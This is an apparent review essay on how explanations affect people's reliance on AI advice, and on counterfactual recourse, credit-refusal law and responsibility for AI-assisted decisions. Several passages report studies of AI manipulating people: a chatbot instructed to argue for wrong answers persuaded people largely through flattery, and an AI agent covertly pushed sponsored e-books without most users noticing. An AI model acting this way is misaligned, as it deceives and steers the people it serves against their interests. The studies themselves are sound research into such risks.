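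Checking citations is hard work even for people used to it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed people about scholarly papers, and 96 of the 203 participants said that checking citations took substantial mental effort. Some wanted the cited passage to appear in a pop-up beside the claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract every passage in a source that supports or contradicts a claim. The reader could then check a few sentences instead of searching the whole paper, but would have to trust the model not to miss a passage that contradicts the claim.

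## What explanations do to reliance

People often cannot check AI advice, or do not try to, so they accept or reject it on weaker grounds. Many researchers hope explanations will help people rely on the advice appropriately. But "appropriate reliance" has two meanings, and a decision can be appropriate in one sense but not the other.

### Judging the result or the strategy

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because assessing it requires knowing the correct answer. Agreement with correct advice and error recovery both measure outcome-graded reliance.

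Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when they should expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise decide for themselves. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. Judged by the outcome, this was over-reliance, but the strategy was sensible and the person should do the same next time.

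What people should expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only how often they and the AI are right overall should always go with whichever is right more often, so they can match its accuracy but not beat it. Someone who also knows something about the case can do better. For example, a camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. It can also help to know which kinds of answer are reliable. If a screening system hardly ever raises a false alarm, a doctor can accept its positive results and concentrate on the negative ones. An explanation could also change what a person should expect, but Fok and Weld think it rarely helps unless the person can use it to verify the answer.

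Strategy-graded reliance is a fairer standard for someone who cannot know the outcome in advance. But it is harder to measure, because the experimenter has to work out what each person should have expected rather than check their decisions against known answers.

### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a way to do this. It considers only the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and defines the reliance level as

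γ = Pr( final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer )

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of case and always follows the one more likely to be right. People with a higher γ over-rely on the AI, and those with a lower γ under-rely on it.

Even someone with exactly the right γ can follow the AI on the wrong cases. In an invented example, a loan officer and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no loan decisions, so exactly one of the two is right each time. Sixty applicants are employees, and the model is right about 50 of them. The other 40 are self-employed, and the model, which often misjudges their income, is right about only 10. Always following the model gives 60 right answers. The ideal officer follows it for employees and overrules it for the self-employed, which gives 50 +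 30 = 80.

| | Follows the model on | Right answers | Lost through the wrong rate | Lost through the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal officer | All 60 employees | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer A | 60 applicants at random | 52 | 0 | 28 |
| Officer B | All 60 employees and 20 of the self-employed | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Officer C | 80 applicants at random | 56 | 10 | 14 |

To separate the two losses, the framework calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the model exactly as often as the officer does. Let *R* be the ideal score, *R*<sup>m</sup> the ideal score at the officer's own γ, and *B* the officer's actual score. Let Δ be the gap between the ideal score and the score from always following the better of the two, here 80 − 60 = 20. Then

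reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sup>m</sup>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*<sup>m</sup> − *B*) / Δ

For Officer C, the reliance loss is (80 − 70) / 20 = 0.5 and the discrimination loss is (70 − 56) / 20 = 0.7. Officer A follows the model at exactly the appropriate rate and still does worst. An officer who cannot tell when the model is wrong should follow it every time, because the model is right in most disagreements. An explanation that made Officer C more sceptical of the model in general, without showing which applications to doubt, would therefore make that officer's decisions worse.

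The distinction also resolves a puzzle in earlier research. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people accept 85 of its right answers and 8 of its 10 wrong ones. They get 87 cases right. Most of their 13 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, so they seem to over-rely on the AI. But they would have got 90 right by accepting every answer, so they also seem to under-rely on it. They have trouble telling right advice from wrong, since they rejected five right answers to catch two wrong ones.

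### Logic questions with an equally good AI

Bansal and colleagues ran into this puzzle in their own experiment. Besides the sentiment task, where explanations had little to add, they gave people four-choice logic questions from the LSAT. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that nobody could do well just by deferring to it. One group saw only the AI's advice. Others also saw an explanation of its top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a display that switched between one and two explanations.

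In every group, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not significantly improve results. The explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance.

The reanalysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* confirms that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. A designer who urged people to trust the AI less would therefore be addressing the smaller problem.

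The size of the larger problem is uncertain. The reanalysis estimated the ideal score by assuming a decision-maker who had learned from the experiment's own results, which exaggerates what anybody could achieve. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar questions, led to the same conclusions.

### Complementary performance as a standard

The LSAT groups all achieved complementary performance, so that standard could not show whether the explanations had helped. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue more broadly that complementary performance should not be the gold standard for work with AI.

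A bad team can meet this standard, because it is relative to how well the human and the AI each perform alone. If a doctor diagnoses 40% of patients correctly and an AI 45%, a team that diagnoses 50% correctly achieves complementary performance while misdiagnosing half of its patients. But no team can meet the standard with an AI that never makes mistakes, although a doctor who accepted all its answers would always be right.

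Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the better of the doctor and the AI would diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly, and together they diagnose 82 correctly. Among ten patients from a minority, the number of correct diagnoses could still fall from eight to six. The standard also leaves out the time and resources that decisions require, so a gain of one percentage point counts as a success even if every decision takes twice as long.

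Another objection is that researchers can calculate complementary performance only afterwards, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept the advice about today's patient. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy measures in general have this limitation. They also complain that complementary performance lacks a theory of how human and AI knowledge combine.

Their remedy draws on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a record of complementary performance is evidence that a particular way of working with an AI is reliable. It should count alongside other evidence, such as tests on the right kinds of patients, training for the staff and monitoring after each update. A patient could then have good reason to accept a diagnosis without understanding any explanation of it.

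The proposal gives no rule for weighing these kinds of evidence, and Ferrario and colleagues say that the weights depend on the setting. Two regulators could therefore examine the same hospital and reach different conclusions. The most useful comparison for the narrower question of whether explanations help is between people who see the advice with an explanation and people who see only the advice.

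### Average effects

The best-known meta-analysis in this field, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pools the results of more than 100 studies. According to Ferrario and colleagues, it found that people with an AI often did better than people alone, but on average did not achieve complementary performance. Combining the two had a significantly negative effect on prediction tasks, compared with the better of the two alone, and a positive effect on creative tasks, such as making images or writing text. Neither explanations nor confidence figures reliably led to complementary performance.

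*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) as showing that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does.

Explanations have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, so an average close to zero does not mean that every explanation is useless.

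### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their usual work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory with every available worker on one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 products from photographs. Beside each photograph they saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI had located a possible defect.

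In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They too saw an AI's score, either alone or with a heatmap.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
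| Agreement with correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective products a worker rejects and the share of faultless ones they approve. A worker therefore can't score well by approving everything, even when defects are rare.

In the factory, heatmaps made workers more likely to follow the AI's correct advice and to overrule its wrong advice. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps did better than that. Workers with heatmaps and workers without them both took about five seconds per product.

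The radiologists also did better with heatmaps, but only because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice. They overruled fewer of its errors. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the whole improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and about 68% without. The AI alone cleared about 93% of these but missed 28.6% of the lesions. Agreeing with it more often therefore helped with healthy patients, but could be dangerous for patients whose lesions it missed.

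Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so they do not show how much the advice itself helped or whether people with AI did better than people alone. The heatmaps may have helped mainly by showing workers where to look. A worker who looks at the marked spot and sees a missing component can reject the product even if the heatmap does not accurately describe the AI's calculation.

### Pictures of similar birds

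Explanations did not help laypeople identify birds in a study by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The 274 participants named the species in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The AI was right on seven of the 12 birds, about as often as the participants.

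One group saw only the AI's suggestion. Other groups also saw SHAP highlighting of the parts that influenced the AI, two photographs the AI treated as similar, or both photographs with highlighting. Because everyone answered before seeing the suggestion, the researchers could measure how often people with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and how often people with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

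| | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar birds | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar birds with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any kind of explanation improved reliance. Explanations that showed similar birds led people to give up more of their right answers. In a second part of the experiment, the same explanations seemed to help people predict the AI's answers, another case of people understanding a model better without deciding better. Individuals varied widely around these averages, partly because each person saw few cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

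All four groups ended up more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI. When the researchers split participants by ability, only the more able people who saw no explanation clearly did better than both, and the evidence for their improvement was weak. Splitting people by their first answers also exaggerates the weaker group's gains, because some of them had just been unlucky on those answers.

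Similar cases had worked well in the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, where people judged incomes and professions. The results may differ because each of those cases came with its true answer and the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues left both out so that this group wouldn't get more information than the group with highlighting. Their participants could see that the AI had found birds that looked alike, but not whether it had named those birds correctly.

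### Warnings of bias in parole decisions

Explanations might improve the fairness of decisions as well as their accuracy. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when they see a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The 48 participants, none of them experts, granted or denied parole to invented candidates. Each participant did this in three conditions, in an order that varied between participants: without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart.

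The researchers took real criminal histories from the data behind the COMPAS risk score and used each one to create four candidates: a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman. Sex and ethnicity therefore contained no information about reoffending, so any difference in how people treated the groups was a sign of bias.

People who saw the chart showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But this comparison combines the effect of the chart with that of the advice, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. Adding the chart to the balanced advice improved fairness only marginally, although people also performed the task better.

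A random number generator produced the bias figures on the charts, so participants could not have learned anything true about the AI from them. The charts may have reminded participants to watch for bias, in which case a one-sentence warning might work as well. Lai and Tan's random heatmaps similarly raised accuracy on hotel reviews without containing any information. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without explaining anything, and only a comparison with a sham explanation would show this.

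### Why some explanations helped

Part of the answer is how accurate the AI was compared with the people it advised. In both of Senoner's experiments, people who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, so anything that made them accept more of its advice was likely to raise their accuracy. The studies with logic questions and birds matched the AI to the participants' own ability, so accepting more advice did not help by itself. The AI's greater accuracy could explain the radiologists' improvement, but not the factory workers', because they also caught more of the AI's errors.

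The factory workers could probably check the advice more easily than the radiologists. Once a heatmap marks the right spot, a worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless product and see that a component is missing. A radiologist still has to judge whether the shadow at the marked spot is a lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they make verification easy. The result for the logic questions could also have been different, since rationales from a newer language model helped the students in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

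Expertise probably matters too, but it was not enough to improve the radiologists' error recovery. Comparing these experiments can only suggest causes, because they differed in many ways. An experiment could test the role of checking by giving the same workers the same heatmaps with and without the reference picture.

Agreeing more often with a good AI makes people more accurate, but an organisation could get this benefit more easily by telling them to follow the AI. The factory heatmaps also led workers to reject more wrong advice, which such an instruction could not do.

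### How persuasive the explanation is

Language models can easily produce an explanation that argues for whatever answer the system has given. Marusich and colleagues tested how much the strength of the argument matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

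The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more often (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = .03). The neutral style produced the clearest increase. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

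Accuracy can stay the same while reliance rises if people also accept more wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, though they looked for this only after seeing the main results.

The experiment isolates the effect of explanations well, because the researchers used only cases in which the model's prediction was the same in every style. But people who saw explanations had longer to consider each case, since the text appeared word by word and they could not answer until it finished. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down even after the text had finished. In the two persuasive groups, 22.5% and 23.8% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30.0% of those who saw only its prediction, but this difference may be due to chance.

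### Arguing back and forth

People can question a chatbot, which gives it more opportunities to persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of one-line hints and conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some groups saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer, while others discussed each of the five questions for up to five minutes with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

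Conversations were substantially more persuasive than hints, so what the model said had an effect beyond the advice itself. But there was little evidence that the model argued more effectively for true answers than for false ones. True answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident. The model's reasons may not account for all of the extra persuasion, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

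Experience helped people only if they learned the correct answers. In groups with feedback, a model that had been consistently right persuaded people 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell a good model from a bad one by the quality of its arguments. In many real decisions, feedback comes late or never. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and a child-protection specialist who closes a case may never learn what happened to the child.

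People may also fail to notice that they have been steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with ordinary search placement, little more than chance, and 61.2% of the time when the agent tried to persuade them. The vast majority did not detect the promotion. This comparison does not separate the effect of the agent's recommendations from the effect of the reasons it gave.

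### Advice that needs no argument

A short AI answer with no explanation can change how people decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose a language model and questions that it almost always answered wrongly.

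In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In an experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some people with AI must have given up right answers they would otherwise have found. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and people without it averaged 29.6.

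All the participants with AI saw the same kind of brief answer, so these experiments measure the effect of advice, not explanations. But they do show that by the time people read an explanation, the answer has usually already made them less willing to admit they don't know. The experiments don't show what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case answering more questions could be sensible.

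People using AI regained some caution when money was at stake. In one experiment, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41%.

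## Using an account of the process: contesting, correcting and answering for decisions

Researchers usually test explanations on people who must accept or reject AI advice. Other people have questions about the process itself. An applicant may want to know why a landlord turned them down, an engineer may want to know what a model has wrongly learned, and a manager may have to answer for a decision that a system recommended. Explanations look better suited to these people, because they are asking about the model.

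### A refused tenant

Suppose a landlord's system gives each applicant a score:

score = 2 × years of rental history + annual income in tens of thousands of dollars

The system accepts anyone who scores at least 12. An applicant with one year of rental history and an income of $60,000 scores 2 + 6 = 8, so the system refuses them. Two counterfactual explanations are true of this refusal. The applicant would have scored 6 + 6 = 12 with three years of rental history, or 2 + 10 = 12 with an income of $100,000.

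The applicant may be unable to act on either. Few people can raise their income by two-thirds. Building the rental history would mean renting for two more years from another landlord who accepts tenants with only one year of history. If every landlord in town uses the same system, there may be no such landlord.

The explanation is much more useful if the file is wrong. If the applicant has rented for three years but a former landlord never reported two of them, the applicant now knows which record to correct.

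Raising the score is also different from becoming a better tenant. If someone's cousin adds them to the lease of a flat they never live in, they gain rental history without paying rent. Someone who saves a year's rent becomes a much safer tenant, but their score stays at 8.

### What the advice takes for granted

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations naming just a few facts about a person are useful to that person only under four assumptions, which often fail.

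One assumption is that each change in a fact corresponds to something a person can do. A borrower who needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job. But if the model also counts time with the current employer, the move resets that figure to zero and the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise increases both income and time with the employer, so a smaller raise than the one in the explanation would be enough.

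A program also has only the training data with which to compare different facts. To find the "nearest" change that would alter the decision, it needs to know, for example, how much income is equivalent to a year of employment. It usually works this out from how widely each fact varies among past applicants. A year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income with one lender's data and $10,000 with another's, and neither figure reflects which change is easier for this applicant.

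The explanation also assumes that the facts matter only for this decision. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay just to improve a credit application.

Finally, it assumes that the model stays the same, that increasing a favorable factor always helps, and that the outcome is a simple yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time the borrower has followed it. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. A borrower who follows the advice may still qualify only for a loan with a high interest rate.

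A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. The lender also chooses which facts to mention, and could choose those that lead the applicant to its most profitable loan. Offering many counterfactuals would leave the choice to the applicant, but would gradually reveal how the model works. Anyone who guesses that the score is a simple sum can already work out from the two counterfactuals about the flat that a year of rental history counts as much as $20,000 of income.

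### Actions with side effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse how changing one fact affects others. In their example, a bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The counterfactual explanations are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 in the first explanation.

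Side effects can also make the advice fail. A farmer might follow a recommendation to plant rice at a higher altitude, but the air is colder there, so the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the facts named in a counterfactual is sure to work only if those facts do not influence any others the model uses.

One recommendation is to search for the action that takes the person the least effort, instead of the smallest change in the data. This requires knowing how the facts affect one another, which a lender rarely knows. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse, meaning an action that will change the decision, without the full causal model. It also cites a method that makes success likely when only the general pattern of causes is known.

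### Reasons that lead nowhere

Many lenders explain refusals by listing the facts with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, calculated how often such a list would help a refused applicant. They trained models on three public credit datasets, listed up to four facts for each refusal, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. These are the results for logistic regression models:

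| Dataset | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one fact | LIME lists that include no such fact | SHAP lists that include no such fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% |

The attribution methods are only part of the problem. In the home-equity data, 22.2% of refused applicants could not have won approval through any change they could make, and another 36.8% needed to change at least two facts together. So even a perfect list could have named a fact that was enough to change on its own for only 41.0% of refused applicants. SHAP named one for 22.7%, just over half of those it could have helped. Leaving out facts that nobody can change, such as age, raised the 22.7% to 29.7%.

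A list can also mislead by omitting the direction and size of the change. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%, so an applicant who reduced their credit use further could have been rejected. For another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, the only change in income that would have won approval was a decrease of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a pattern, or that anyone would allow it to. Cheon and colleagues trained this model themselves, and a lender might have caught the problem before using it.

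Their alternative is a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a fact that would lead to approval. If the refused tenant's income could rise to $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 or $100,000, only one of the four would lead to approval, so income scores 1/4. If their rental history could reach 2, 3, 4 or 5 years, three of the four would, so it scores 3/4. The scores depend on which changes count as possible, but a score of zero for every fact identifies people whom a list of reasons would only mislead. The study calculated what models would do and involved no applicants, so it does not show how people respond to either kind of list.

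### The duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

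The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. A lender using the rental formula could therefore legally give either of two main reasons for the same refusal. If people who only just pass average 1.5 years and $90,000, the refused applicant is one point behind them on history and three behind on income, so the main reason is income. If all applicants average 4 years and $70,000, the applicant is six points behind on history and one behind on income, so the main reason is rental history.

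According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a 2022 CFPB circular stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for a refusal. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the CFPB's sample list of reasons when none of them accurately described the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars.

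Besides supporting recourse, these notices can expose discrimination or an error in the file. For those purposes, the most important fact may be one that the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation could offer advice about income and so hide the fact that the decision depended mainly on race. The results of Cheon and colleagues therefore count against using attributions as advice, but not against using them as evidence for a complaint.

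European law ties explanations more closely to the right to contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, but the information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

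The Court ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

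CK would still have to trust the company's account. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her the formula, her value on each factor and a list of other scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check that account. Under the ruling, a company that regards such information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access is not compatible with this requirement.

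Having an employee approve each decision may not be enough to avoid the GDPR right. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that in an earlier case, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. It gives those affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. For a loan decision, feature attributions alone would not be enough, because they leave out what the loan officer did with the score. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

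### Finding what a model has wrongly learned

The wolf classifier that relied on snow is the best-known example of how explanations can reveal a model's faults. But the researchers had deliberately trained it on misleading photographs, so they already knew the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also reveal faults to people who do not know what to look for.

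They trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue (a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the training data who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned to use the tag, they added it to other X-rays and counted how often the model switched its answer to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as flawed only if it switched more than 85% of the time.

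Heatmaps usually marked the tag when it was in the image. But they also tended to mark it when the model was sound and did not use the tag, so an engineer could easily have blamed the wrong model. Heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background, which has no obvious shape.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

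| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. A concept score measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as "hospital tag", so someone must already suspect the tag to test for it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since heatmaps and concept scores moved people from favouring the flawed model to the middle of the scale, but a neutral opinion would probably not keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

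Anyone who suspects that the tag affects the output can check by rerunning the model with the tag added, as the researchers did. An explanation would be most valuable for identifying a possible cause that no one had suspected, and these methods did worst at that.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal an unknown cue, and concludes, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective. A high score means the explanations contain the necessary information, but a person still has to notice it.

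Bad explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's answers and then predicted its decisions on new images. In one experiment, the classifier had learned from biased pictures of huskies and wolves, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its decisions badly. Explanations that carried no information about the classifier made people's predictions less accurate than they were with no explanation.

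People also make up their own explanations when the one they are given is incomplete. In the user study in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants who saw only highlighted words often ignored them or invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. Others saw a language model's descriptions of the pattern of language that a word might represent. They examined the descriptions carefully and could compare the model's reasoning with their own. However, they tended to accept descriptions that matched what they already believed, which would not help them find a fault they shared with the model.

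Extra information can even increase support for a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment in which some participants saw a basic explanation of a biased model and others also saw additions such as accuracy statistics. As the title indicates, the additions increased support for the model without giving people good reason to support it. An accuracy figure is an average, so it is poor evidence of whether a model discriminates.

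### Answering for the decision

Someone who acts on AI advice may later have to answer for the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this often requires access to the system's reasons, even if the explanation does not make decisions more accurate. Their argument has four premises:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs somebody, there should be a person who can properly be blamed for it.
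2. If a system decides alone, there is often no such person, so a human should make the final decision.
3. People are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
4. Someone who uses a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it is often not in that position.

They conclude that the human needs an explanation of the recommendation.

In Baum and colleagues' main example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, below other applicants because of her race and gender, and a manager called Herbert rejects her. They defend the first premise by arguing that the prospect of blame makes managers careful, and that April deserves someone who can apologise and make amends. They think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent the person responsible and call for sanctions, though a critic might reply that April needs only someone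 who can give reasons for the decision and regret it.

One objection to the second premise is that the developers, or whoever bought the system, could take the blame. Baum and colleagues reply that so many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to find one at fault. Even careful developers may be unable to foresee a particular biased output, and they may have built the least biased system possible. This reply is about moral blame, and Baum and colleagues accept that the law might still make a company pay for the harm. They also grant that full automation can be acceptable when stakes are very low or there is no time for a human to step in.

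Philosophers widely accept the third premise. If someone turns on a light and a freak wiring fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good grounds to think the system fair, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her.

The fourth premise is the most contested. Baum and colleagues support it with a case in which Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The omission may reflect bias in the system, or it may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

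When Herbert and the system disagree, he could follow whichever has the better record. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but the records may be equally good or impossible to establish. An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. They answer the further objection that such disagreements are rare by saying that a system which only confirms Herbert's opinion is pointless. That goes too far, because such a system could still save him time by sorting hundreds of applications that he would never have read.

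Herbert might also learn what he needs without an explanation of April's case. If an audit showed that the system ranks Black women below equally qualified applicants, he would have good reason to suspect discrimination. Baum and colleagues note that such audits are difficult, because developers often lack data on protected characteristics and the overall statistics can hide bias. But where an audit is possible, it weakens the claim that Herbert needs the system's reasons.

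Baum and colleagues favour explanations that list the system's reasons, with the weight and role of each. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. A counterfactual explanation might be that without the bribe, the system would have recommended her. This does not tell Herbert whether the system counted the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely stopped counting Yale in her favour, and he might agree with only one of these.

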